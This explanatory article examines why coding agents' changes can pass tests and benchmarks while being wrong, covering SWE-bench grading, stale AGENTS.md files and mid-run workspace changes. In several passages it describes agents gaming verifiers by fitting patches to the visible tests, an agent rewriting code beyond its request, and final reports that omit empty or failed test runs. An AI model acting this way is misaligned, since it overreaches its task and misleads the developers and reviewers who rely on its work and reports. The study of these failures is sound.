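# How changes made by coding agents pass checks while being wrong

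## What does a coding agent do, and how is its work checked?

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and executing commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A developer gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add, and it returns a set of edits and a message describing them. Developers check the edits by running the project's tests and having a colleague or another program review the change. They also choose between agents partly by their scores on public benchmarks. A change can pass all of these checks and still be wrong, or be right for reasons that have little to do with the agent. The cause may be the agent's instructions, files that changed during the work, the check itself, human help that nobody reported, or a reviewer's misplaced trust.

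### One run from start to finish

In an invented example, an online shop shows an average rating for each product, and a user reports that the page crashes for a product with no ratings yet. A developer passes the report to a coding agent.

The model in a coding agent only takes in and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that does everything else. It supplies the model's instructions and tools, keeps its history and determines when it stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness builds a prompt containing general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, a description of which folders it may write to, the project's own instructions and the current working directory, followed by the developer's request.

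A project's own instructions usually sit in an instruction file, commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The file is ordinary Markdown with no required fields. A sample on the AGENTS.md format's page lists commands for installing the project and running its tests, along with the line "Fix any test or type errors until the whole suite is green." According to that page, more than 60,000 open-source projects use the format. A large project can keep a separate file for each package, and the file nearest to the edited code takes precedence. The format doesn't link instructions to the code they describe, so somebody has to notice when the two no longer match.

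The model responds to the prompt with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a message with no tool call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for a request to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. For the shop's bug, the agent would probably search for the function that computes the average, read it, add a few lines and run any tests the project already has.

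A model's context is the text it receives at a given step, which includes instructions, earlier messages, the contents of files it has opened, and the output of its commands. The harness mostly adds to the context without changing the older parts. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the server can reuse earlier computation. A file that the agent read at step 3 is therefore still in the context at step 40, in the wording it had at step 3. When the context nears its maximum length, the harness replaces the history with something shorter, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

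The run ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, such as "Fixed the crash for products without scores. All tests pass." Control then returns to the developer. The model generates this final message the same way as all its other text, and the loop that Bolin describes doesn't compare it with the trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions and tool results.

### From the run to the merged change

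On a shared project, the developer or the agent normally opens a pull request before the edits go into the main code. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes from one branch of the code into another. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, it contains a description, the discussion, the commit history, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which shows the added and removed lines and is where reviewers comment. It does not include the trajectory, so unless somebody attaches that, reviewers judge the edits without seeing how the agent arrived at them.

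The automated checks come from continuous integration (CI). Each time somebody pushes new commits, a server builds the code and runs the project's tests, often with style and security checks, and the results appear in the pull request. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, a change is ready for a team member to review or merge once all its tests pass. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* explains that a project can use branch protection rules to disable the merge button until the pull request has an approving review and passing CI checks. The reviewer may be a person or an automated reviewer, which is a language model that reads a proposed change and comments on it, approves it or rejects it.

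CI runs the tests on the branch under review, including any that the agent wrote or edited in the same pull request. A green result therefore means the code passes the tests as they are on that branch.

### How a benchmark grades a patch

A verifier is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a change, such as a test suite in CI. Benchmarks also need verifiers, because nobody can read thousands of patches (files that list the lines to add and remove) by hand each time a new agent appears. Many coding benchmarks follow the design introduced in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

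They started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept merged ones that resolved an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, and also changed the project's test files. They then split each developer's change in two. The edits to test files became the test patch. All the other edits became the reference patch, the solution that the project itself had adopted. For each pull request they ran the tests in the edited test files twice, before and after applying the reference patch, and sorted them by result:

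- Fail-to-pass tests fail without the reference patch and pass with it. They stand for the request.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both times. They guard behaviour that the change should leave alone.

SWE-bench excluded pull requests that had no fail-to-pass test. It also excluded those whose tests called functions or classes introduced by the reference patch, because an agent cannot guess such names from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI later had 93 professional developers review the tasks for vague issues and for tests that would reject good solutions, and released 500 that passed this review under the name SWE-bench Verified.

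An agent that attempts a task receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It hands back a patch, and the grading program does the following:

1. Reset the code to its state before the fix and install it.
2. Apply the test patch.
3. Apply the agent's patch. If it does not apply cleanly, repair its formatting and try once more.
4. Run the test files named in the test patch.
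5. Read the log and record a result for each test.

The task counts as solved only if the log shows that every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passed. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that fixes half of the bug scores the same as no patch. The reference patch was used only to determine which tests belong in which group. The program never compares the agent's code with it, so the agent can solve the problem in a different way.

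The score therefore depends entirely on the tests. In SWE-bench, 40% of the tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests and the rest have one. A median of 51 further tests per task check existing behaviour, but they all come from the test files that the developers edited for that pull request. If the agent's patch breaks something that only a test in another file would reveal, the score does not change.

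Which tests the agent can see also matters. It can read or run visible tests while working, whereas held-out tests stay hidden and run only afterwards. The fail-to-pass tests in SWE-bench are held out. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) considers this closer to ordinary work than older benchmarks were, since a new bug report does not come with a test that exposes the bug. Many of the pass-to-pass tests are already in the project, and the agent can run them as often as it likes. To hold out a test fully, its result must be hidden as well as its text. If an agent learns that its attempt failed and may try again, the test has influenced the final patch even though the agent never read it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a final check as separate only when both the content and the outcome of its tests stay hidden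 until the patch has been chosen.

### Plausible and correct patches

A patch is plausible if the patched program passes all the tests in the available suite. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) describes a correct patch as one that "fixes and only fixes the bug". A machine can establish plausibility in seconds by running the tests, but they cover only some of the inputs the program may receive, and a correct patch must do what the request meant on all of them.

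Here is the shop's function. Customers may leave a comment without a score, and the database then holds `None` in place of the score.

```python
def average_rating(reviews):
    scores = [r["score"] for r in reviews if r["score"] is not None]
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

The bug report reads: "The product page crashes with a ZeroDivisionError when a product has no scores yet. `average_rating` should return `None` in that case." The agent adds two lines at the top:

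```python
def average_rating(reviews):
    if not reviews:
        return None
    scores = [r["score"] for r in reviews if r["score"] is not None]
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

The grader has one fail-to-pass test and two pass-to-pass tests:

```python
# fail-to-pass
def test_no_scores():
    assert average_rating([]) is None

# pass-to-pass
def test_average():
    assert average_rating([{"score": 4}, {"score": 2}]) == 3

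def test_ignores_missing_score():
    assert average_rating([{"score": 5}, {"score": None}]) == 5
```

All three pass, so the patch is plausible and a benchmark of this type would record the task as solved. Now consider a product with a single review that has a comment and no score:

```python
average_rating([{"score": None}])   # ZeroDivisionError
```

The list of reviews is not empty, so the new check lets it through. The next line filters out the missing score, nothing remains, and the function divides by zero. This is the crash the user reported, for a product that has no scores yet. A correct patch would put `if not scores: return None` after the filter instead. The tests give the same results for both patches. Measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, would not have revealed the error either, because the three tests together execute every line of the patched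 function, even though none of them gives it a non-empty list in which every score is missing.

Researchers in automated program repair, a field that generated patches before language models were used for it, call a patch like this an overfitting patch because it fits the tests more closely than it fits the requirement.

Asking the agent to write more tests might not help. If it took "no scores" to mean "no reviews", its own test would probably use an empty list too. Wu and colleagues make the general point that a new test can check more behaviour and still share the misreading that produced the faulty patch. A verifier can also be less strict than the tests it runs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) call an acceptance test a "weak proxy" if it checks some easier property instead of the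 right output, for example only that the program finished with exit code 0, the conventional signal for "no error".

Tests also sometimes fail correct changes. If the report had asked only that the page stop crashing, a patch that returned the text "no ratings yet" might have met the shop's needs but failed the test that expects `None`.

### Where a run can go wrong

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) starts from a similar situation, in which the agent has finished, the tests pass and a reviewer is looking at a compact diff. The record at that point may not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered, or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. In the shop's case the tests are at fault, but a fault elsewhere in the run could have produced an equally convincing result.

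Suppose the shop's AGENTS.md still contains a stale instruction, "a missing score is 0 in the database", which was true until a colleague changed the database last spring. An agent that follows it may write code that filters out zeros, and then write tests that use zeros for missing scores, which the code passes.

The agent also relies on what it has already read of the files, which can change during a run. Suppose a colleague, or a second agent in the same folder, renames the field `score` to `stars` while the agent is working. The agent's context still holds the old version of the function, which is now a stale observation, and the agent keeps making edits to fit code that no longer exists. The growing gap between what the agent takes to be true of the workspace and what is true of it is called state drift.

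A check may also measure only part of what was requested. The faulty patch above could be an honest misreading of the report. An agent that can see the tests, or gets their results after every attempt, may also arrive at a patch that does little more than pass them. In the extreme case, the patch returns the expected answer for the exact inputs in the test file. The term "verifier overfitting" covers any change that satisfies the particular verifier but not the request.

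Even when the code is correct, a report can be wrong about who did the work. Suppose the developer notices the comment-only review halfway through, types a hint, and later lists the task among those the agent solved by itself. Anyone who relies on that false claim to decide how much supervision the next task needs will supervise too little.

Finally, a person or an automated system accepts the change. The reviewer of the shop's pull request sees two added lines, passing checks and a message that the crash is gone. The lines look reasonable. To find the fault, the reviewer would have to check the filter below them, which the agent did not change, and think of a product whose only review has no score. Nobody can tell from an approval whether the reviewer considered that case.

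## What does an agent do when the documentation is out of date?

In most experiments so far, coding agents followed an outdated instruction file even when the existing code contradicted it. When the file gives an outdated coding convention, the agent's new code follows it. An outdated path or command usually makes the agent waste a few steps but changes little in the final patch.

### How instruction files go stale

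The shop's AGENTS.md became wrong when a colleague changed how the database stores a missing score and didn't update the file. No test failed. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, point out that compilers, tests and CI constantly exercise code and so catch many mismatches quickly, whereas documentation depends on somebody remembering to edit it. Agents also tend to update documentation later than code. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, found that in agents' pull requests with several commits and changes to both, the code changed first 4.7 times more often than the documentation did.

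*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 popular open-source projects and found 24 whose instruction file had not changed since its first commit. Development had continued in all 24, and two of them had more than 1,500 later commits. An unchanged file may still be correct, so this is only a warning sign that it could be out of date.

Treude and Baltes searched for stale names in the instruction files of 356 randomly sampled public repositories. They used DOCER, a checker that researchers had built for README files. DOCER extracts whatever looks like the name of a function, file or constant, and flags it as stale if the source code contained it when somebody first committed the instruction file but no longer does. It flagged 230 of 18,048 names (1.3%), spread across 82 repositories (23.0% of the sample). Half of the affected repositories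 had only one stale name. In the dagu project, for example, a CLAUDE.md file still mentions a function `runDAGs` that no longer exists.

The 23.0% figure is rough. One of the two researchers inspected 50 flagged names and judged 32 genuine, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear. On the other hand, DOCER misses any name that entered the file in a later edit. It is also poorly suited to detecting stale conventions. If a team moves from `print` to a logging library, the line "Use print() for progress messages" names a function that every Python installation still has.

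Active maintenance shortens the time that documentation is out of date but doesn't eliminate it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, traced a few cases in large projects. The database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the web library React, but a file for agents still listed version 18 for another 13 days. In Codex's own repository, the maintainers deleted a document, but an instruction to update it stayed in an AGENTS.md file for 24 more days.

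### Whether agents follow the file at all

A stale line can do harm only if agents act on it, and there is only weak evidence that instruction files improve results. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents with and without an automatically generated instruction file on 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own file. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the SWE-bench tasks and 2 points on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. Generated files also raised the cost per task by 20% on the SWE-bench tasks and 23% on the others.

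Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found that context files had no measurable effect on success either, in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, although a study this small would miss even a 30-point difference almost half the time. Among the near-misses, one agent built a whole optimisation correctly except for a bug, and another chose the wrong design for refreshing a login token. An instruction file could hardly have prevented either mistake.

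Yet the same experiments show that agents follow the instructions in these files. In Gloaguen and colleagues' runs, agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. One of Khatri's projects had a warning in its AGENTS.md that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per run instead of 3.67, though those figures come from only a handful of tasks. Instruction files thus seem to affect how an agent works much more than whether it passes the tests, and an incorrect line could have the same effect.

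### When the file and the code follow different conventions

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when documentation conflicts with existing code. The workspace contained a document, STYLE.md, with ten rules, and existing modules that broke some or all of them. For example, one rule was to handle money as whole cents, but the modules used floating-point division, which can introduce rounding errors. The agent then wrote a series of new functions, and a script checked which convention each one used. Across 39 trials with three models in one harness and another model in a second harness, the agents followed the document on every decision where it conflicted with the code.

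In some of these trials, the document contained the better practice, so the agents might just have been writing good code. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore also put the worse practice in the document and the better one in the code. The agents still followed the document, even when this meant dividing money into floating-point numbers.

In a follow-up, the researchers scored 3,385 decisions. Agents chose the better form 100% of the time when given a correct standard, 33% when given none, and 0% when given one that demanded the worse form. Deleting a stale standard would therefore have helped, but agents were still unreliable at picking up an unwritten convention from the surrounding code.

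Xu and Wu moved the conflict into the instruction file that the harness loads automatically, where developers normally meet it. They wrote 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules, passing tests, and a request that described only what a new feature should do. Writing the feature involved four or five choices between two conventions, such as `print` or logging. For each choice, the file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used the other. The choices came from 16 kinds, and for each kind the file prescribed one convention in some projects and the opposite in others, so a model that simply preferred logging would gain nothing overall.

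Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol attempted each project twice under two conditions, for a total of 320 runs. In one condition, the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects, contained an extra sentence. It told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" wherever documentation and code disagree, and to list the inconsistencies in its final reply.

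Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the stale file and 4.2% matched the code. The rest matched neither. The two agents differed in what else they did:

| | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices matching the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Replies naming the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
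| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Claude Code nearly always mentioned the conflict and then followed CLAUDE.md. In one reply it listed four existing modules that use logging and other conventions "which go against CLAUDE.md", as if the modules were wrong. All 80 of its runs passed both the project's original tests and the researchers' held-out tests for the new feature, even though most of the new code did not match the project.

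Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 runs it went beyond the request and rewrote existing modules to fit the file, removing a median of 198 lines from 9 files. The original tests failed in 17 of those runs. In one project, it replaced an enumeration called `Column` with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import `Column`. Xu and Wu had restored the original test files before running them. Ordinary CI has no such step, so a rewrite that also changed the tests to match could still pass.

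With the sentence in place, 91.4% of choices matched the existing code, and the rewrites stopped. The sentence combines an order of precedence with a request to report conflicts. Xu and Wu did not test the two halves separately, so the request may have contributed by making the agent look for conflicts.

### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how each source reaches the model. The harness puts the instruction file into a user message at the start of the session, and Claude Code introduces it with the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written." The code comes later, as the output of a tool that opens files. AI companies train their models to rank system and user messages above text from tools to guard against prompt injection, in which a stranger takes control of an agent by hiding a command in a web page or a file.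 According to Xu and Wu, the same training leads the model to rank an outdated instruction above the code it once described. The wording adds to the problem, because "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command even though it describes the code as it was when somebody wrote the line.

They predicted from this that an agent that has read the code and seen that it conflicts with the file would still follow the file. They also predicted that a sentence in the user's own instruction file would reverse the outcome, because it has the same standing as the project's file. Both predictions were right. The emphatic introduction can't be the main cause, since Codex CLI adds nothing like it and followed the file even more often than Claude Code.

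However, a simpler explanation, in which it doesn't matter how each text reached the agent, makes the same predictions. A written rule expresses what the team wants more directly than code, which only shows what somebody once did. A new employee who found a style guide and a module that broke it might well follow the guide, mention the module to a colleague, and change course if the manager said the code takes precedence.

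Telling the two explanations apart would require moving the rule out of the instruction file and into a document that the agent opens with a tool, so that rule and code arrive the same way. Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment comes close. STYLE.md was an ordinary file in the workspace, and the agents still followed it every time, which suggests that the delivery route is not the whole explanation. The result isn't decisive, because the tasks apparently told the agent to reread the standard. (The researchers had to rebuild their no-standard condition after finding that its tasks still contained that instruction.) A document carries some of the user's authority when the user tells an agent to consult it. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open.

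There is better support for the general idea that the route by which information reaches an agent matters. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark with 256 rules and 12 models, compares places where a rule can appear. Overall, rules in system prompts, project files and user instructions prevailed over rules in the descriptions of tools and skills. That ordering fits Xu and Wu's account, but the benchmark set rules against other rules, whereas the existing code in Xu and Wu's projects contained no competing rule. Their explanation is plausible, but their experiment would have had the same result if agents simply prefer rules to examples.

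### When the code is what should change

Suppose the shop's developers decide to replace `print` with logging. They add "Use logging for status messages" to AGENTS.md and plan to convert the old modules over the next few months. During those months, the file is right and most of the code is out of date.

An agent would see much the same thing as in Xu and Wu's projects, where a file states one convention and the modules consistently use another. Their set-up doesn't depend on which is newer. If agents behaved the same way during a migration, they would follow the new rule about 90% of the time without the extra sentence. With it, they would follow the old code, which the team is trying to get rid of, about 91% of the time.

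This is an extrapolation, because Xu and Wu limit their claims to projects where the file is the outdated source, and they did not test a migration. The closest evidence is from trials where Mohammadi and colleagues put the better practice in the document and the worse one in the code. The agents did what a migrating team would want, without any added sentence. Such a team would still have to watch for an agent converting old modules nobody asked it to touch, as Codex CLI did when it broke the tests.

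Careful wording in the project's file might avoid the problem. For example, "Older modules still use print; new code uses logging" describes the code accurately, so the file and the code don't conflict. Nobody has measured whether agents would read it that way. An agent with access to the commit history could often check whether the rule or the code changed last. Otherwise, the second half of Xu and Wu's sentence is probably the safest part. Both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs that included it, and a developer who reads such a report can decide whether to correct the file or the code.

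Xu and Wu also suggest that companies train models to distinguish rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, whereas "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so a model can check it against the code. This distinction is harder to make during a migration, because the wording of "Use logging for status messages" doesn't show whether it is a new rule or an old description.

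### When the file names an old path or command

A stale line in an instruction file can also name a command that no longer works or a folder that no longer exists. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) studies three such lines from active open-source projects. Each was correct until the maintainers moved some files, and each stayed in the instruction file through every later edit.

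- In pyflow, a framework for analysing Python programs, the line gave the command `pytest tests/ifds` for running one group of tests. The tests had moved to `tests/analysis/ifds`.
- In aghub, the line was part of a procedure for adding a component and named a folder whose contents had moved to another package.
- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the line gave the location of a piece of code that had moved to another file. The researchers chose tasks close to that code that never required it.

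They inserted small bugs into the three projects, 22 in all, and had Claude Code fix each one with the line left stale, corrected or removed. With two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five to seven repeats, this came to 732 runs. The table shows how many of them used the old path:

| Line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
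| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used an outdated line in the documentation when their task led them to it. Every pyflow fix ended with a test run, so nearly every run included the documented command. In aghub, whether agents followed the outdated line depended on the bug report. When the report described only the general area of the fault, 39 of 40 runs went to the old folder. When it named the faulty function, Haiku went to the old folder in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20, even though Sonnet's report also gave the function's current location. Removing the line did not always help, because in 20 runs the agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

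The pyflow command failed in a way that was easy to miss. In one run, Sonnet found and fixed the bug with a search, a read and an edit, and then ran the documented command to check the fix. It shortened the output with `tail`, a program that prints only the last lines of what it receives. In simplified form, the command was:

```
pytest tests/ifds | tail
```

The folder did not exist, so `pytest` ran no tests and exited with an error. By default, a shell reports only whether the last program in a pipeline succeeded. That program was `tail`, which did succeed, so the harness recorded a successful call. The output did show that no tests had run, and Sonnet made two more attempts before it had a real check. With the corrected line, it needed only one call.

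In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the stale line, the agent made at least one test call that ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its finished fix tested nothing. Haiku's commands often discarded the error message as well.

None of this affected the success rate. Agents fixed the bug in 79 of 80 pyflow runs whether the command was stale, corrected or missing. On four of the eight pyflow bugs, Sonnet produced an identical patch in all 15 runs. Sonnet typically used 7.8 tool calls with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one, although this difference is no longer clear-cut after adjusting for the number of comparisons. With the command deleted, Sonnet also needed 7.8 calls, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference.

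In 130 of the 133 runs that took an old path, the agent later reached the right place, usually by searching the repository. Only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned the outdated path, and none suggested correcting the line that contained it. None of the 732 runs edited an instruction file. Leaving the file alone was reasonable because the developer had only asked for a bug fix, but the next agent would read the same outdated line. A later section covers other failed checks that agents leave out of their reports. Gao and Chen's data suggest that ordinary work wouldn't expose many stale lines. They saw no agent explicitly check code against documentation in 557 real sessions, though their method could not detect an agent's use of a file that the harness had loaded automatically.

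When the documentation names a folder that no longer exists, the agent gets an error, or at least a message in the output, and then looks elsewhere. Instructions therefore don't always outrank tool output, since here agents abandoned an instruction they couldn't carry out because of what a tool returned. When the documentation says to use `print` in a project that has switched to logging, the call still works, so the agent gets no sign that the convention is stale. The stale convention stays in the finished code, where a reviewer who knows the project may notice it, while the detour caused by a stale path leaves no trace in the diff.

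A stale path could still let a wrong patch through. Mehtiyev and colleagues used small bugs that the agents almost always fixed, so there were few wrong patches for an empty test run to miss. On a harder bug, an agent that mistook an empty run for a pass might stop with a faulty fix. Their experiment cannot show how often that would happen.

Stale paths are easier to find than stale conventions. A harness could check whether the paths in an instruction file exist when it loads the file. It could also turn on the shell's `pipefail` option, which makes a pipeline fail if any program in it fails. Mehtiyev and colleagues propose both measures but tested neither. Their results do support correcting a stale line rather than deleting it, since only the corrected version kept every run away from the old path.

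### When the model's own knowledge is out of date

Sometimes the documentation is current and the model's knowledge is out of date. A model learns to use a software library from code written before its training ended, and the library may change afterwards. Mohammadi and colleagues tested what happens when the names a model learned no longer apply. They used Pydantic, a Python data validation library that changed many of its names in version 2.

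The models had to convert a program from version 1 to version 2 of Pydantic without files or tools. In 32 of 36 trials, they passed the same 53 of 79 tests. The researchers then replaced Pydantic's names with new ones without changing its behaviour. In 66 of 70 trials, across seven models from different families, the models passed the same 24 tests. Those tests covered general code that connects the application's parts, and the failures came from places that required the new names.

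In another 52 trials, the researchers changed 5, 10 or 19 names and supplied the replacements. With 5 changes, the models used only the supplied name for 30% of the changed names, and with 10 or 19 this fell to 18%. Otherwise they used the old name, used both, or sometimes invented a third. They mixed old and new names in the same program more often as the number of changes grew, from 8% of the changed names to 39%.

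Models had much less trouble using correct documentation for libraries they had never seen. Mohammadi and colleagues invented four libraries and asked models to convert programs from one version of each to the next. Without the rules for the conversion, none of 154 trials met any of the 12 requirements. With the rules and the source files in the prompt, 299 of 300 trials met at least nine. Correct documentation seems to work well when the model knows nothing about a library, but less well when the model remembers something different from what the documentation says.

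That is harder to reconcile with the STYLE.md trials, where the models followed a written rule whatever their habits were. Perhaps models can switch between two common conventions more easily than they can replace a name they have seen in thousands of programs. *Harness-IF* is consistent with this, as all 12 of its models followed rules less reliably when the rules went against their usual behaviour.

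The renamed library is an artificial case, and the models tested on Pydantic could not run their code. An agent with tools would often get an error after calling a function that no longer exists, and could then look up the new name. But many libraries keep an old function for a while after replacing it, and in that case the call works and the agent gets no error.

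## What happens when the workspace changes while the agent works?

In controlled experiments, coding agents complete far fewer tasks when something relevant in the workspace changes partway through a run. In many of the failed runs, the agent had seen the change but handled it badly, so notifying agents of changes would prevent only some failures.

### A result that was true when the agent read it

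Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a formal definition of a stale observation. Let R be anything an agent can read, such as a file or a database record, and let read_i(R) be what a read of R returns at step i. The harness records this result as the observation o_i. If C_j is the context just before step j, then:

```
stale(o_i, j)  if and only if  o_i is in C_j  and  o_i ≠ read_j(R)
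```

The agent doesn't have to perform the second read. The definition compares the old result with what a read at step j would return.

Their example is an online shop where an order ships free if its total reaches a threshold set in a configuration file. When the agent opens the file, `FREE_SHIPPING_THRESHOLD` is 100, and that value enters its context. The threshold then drops to 50 outside the agent's view. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent compares 60 with 100 and answers no. The threshold in the file is now 50, so the correct answer is yes.

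Many stale observations are harmless. An agent's own edits make its earlier reads stale, but those edits are also in its context. A colleague may also change a line unrelated to the task. Liu and colleagues therefore use the term "stale-observation failure" only when the agent treats the old result as current and produces something that contradicts the present state.

### Where the drift comes from

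State drift has several sources:

- A user or another agent edits the files. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, analysed a collection of real coding sessions and found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of them.
- A tool or session changes. A login expires, for example, or a tool starts to require different arguments, and calls that worked earlier stop working.
- A process restarts. The agent may have learned something about the old process, such as its port number, that isn't true of the new one.
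- The evidence describes an earlier state. A test log from before the latest edit is a common example.
- The harness compresses the context. The summary may leave out a requirement, or preserve a fact that later becomes false.

The formal definition fits the last case poorly, because once the harness has replaced a tool result with a summary, the context no longer contains the original observation to compare with a new read.

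### One run, continued twice

An agent that fails after a change might have failed anyway. To test whether the change caused the failure, *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) let an agent work for a set number of actions, then saved its history and workspace. The agent continued from that save twice, once with nothing changed and once with something relevant to the task changed.

The benchmark has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of change, built on tasks from 17 software projects. Each scenario places the change at nine points, which gives 1,080 pairs of continuations per system. The researchers included a scenario only if an agent that ignored the change would fail and if the agent could still reach at least one solution with its tools. The scores therefore show how agents cope with changes that matter, but do not measure how often changes in ordinary work matter.

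If the workspace changes during a run, the agent has to meet the requirements that apply after the change. It must pass the task's tests, keep valid work that others have added, avoid forbidden side effects, and look at the new state before making further edits. The run fails if the agent fails any applicable check.

All 17 systems did worse after a change. The table shows the five with the highest unchanged scores, plus Kimi-K2.6, which kept the largest share of its successes:

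| System | Unchanged | Changed | Paired success | Share of unchanged successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 20.34% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 16.88% | 26.02% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 14.78% | 26.54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 11.30% | 23.94% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 8.20% | 25.12% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 7.10% | 34.63% |

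Paired success means both continuations succeeded, or the agent had already finished the task before the change was due. Agents did best when the change was visible in the code. When a user added valid code where the agent was about to edit, Kimi-K3 reached 63.50% paired success and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 60.80%. When a collaborator changed something the target code depended on indirectly, GPT-6 Astra reached 57.30%. All 17 systems scored zero on changed tools and sessions and on stale evidence, and 16 scored zero on restarted processes and similar changes.

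The zeros are hard to interpret, because an agent that can't do the task also scores zero. Huang and colleagues published detailed records of 24 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, two for each kind of change. The four cases that involved tool changes or stale evidence also failed in the unchanged continuation, so the change can't fully explain those failures.

Agents succeeded in 11 of the 24 cases when the workspace stayed the same, but in only four of those 11 when it changed. In at least three of the seven cases that failed after the change, the code still passed the task's original tests.

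One case comes from Django, a web framework that records changes to a database's structure as a list of operations. The agent's task was to shorten these lists by dropping both operations when one adds an index and a later one removes it. While the agent worked, a collaborator added `can_reduce_index_with`, a shared function that determines when such operations may be combined. The agent's first version called this function, but a few steps later the agent deleted the function and compared the model and index names directly. All 39 original tests passed because they were written before the function was added and couldn't detect that it was missing.

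The agent had read the new function and used it, so this failure did not come from a stale observation. In the published records, the agent had also looked at the new state before its first edit in at least eight of the 20 changed continuations that failed.

In a Fluentd case, the agent had to stop two threads from colliding in code that collects acknowledgements from servers. A new worker process had replaced the old one, and the code now included a check of which worker an acknowledgement belonged to. The agent inspected that change and fixed the collision, but its version accepted an acknowledgement meant for the old worker.

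The drop of 43 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra isn't the share of runs in which a change led to broken code, because an agent could also fail on procedure. In a scikit-learn case, the original tests passed, but the agent had not consulted the updated source before editing and had edited code outside the permitted area. Some scenarios gave the agent no command for running tests. The comparison also involves some luck, since about 4.5 points of Astra's 24.79% came from pairs in which the changed continuation succeeded and the unchanged one failed.

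The timing of the change had no consistent effect across systems. GPT-6 Astra's paired success was 20.05 points lower when the change came late than when it came early. Both Claude systems also did worse with late changes, while several open-weight systems did slightly better. A late change comes with a longer context and less work left to do, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

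### When the user's edit is wrong

The Django agent failed because it threw away a valid change. Tan and colleagues tested the opposite case, where a user's edit conflicts with the task and the agent has to undo or rework it.

The researchers tested nine models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For nearly every task, a separate AI agent that could see the reference patch wrote a small, plausible edit to the code that needed fixing. These edits averaged seven lines. The researchers kept an edit only if the fail-to-pass tests failed both with the edit alone and with the reference patch added on top. When the agent under test opened or changed that part of the code, the benchmark inserted the edit along with a message from a simulated user. It did this up to three times per run.

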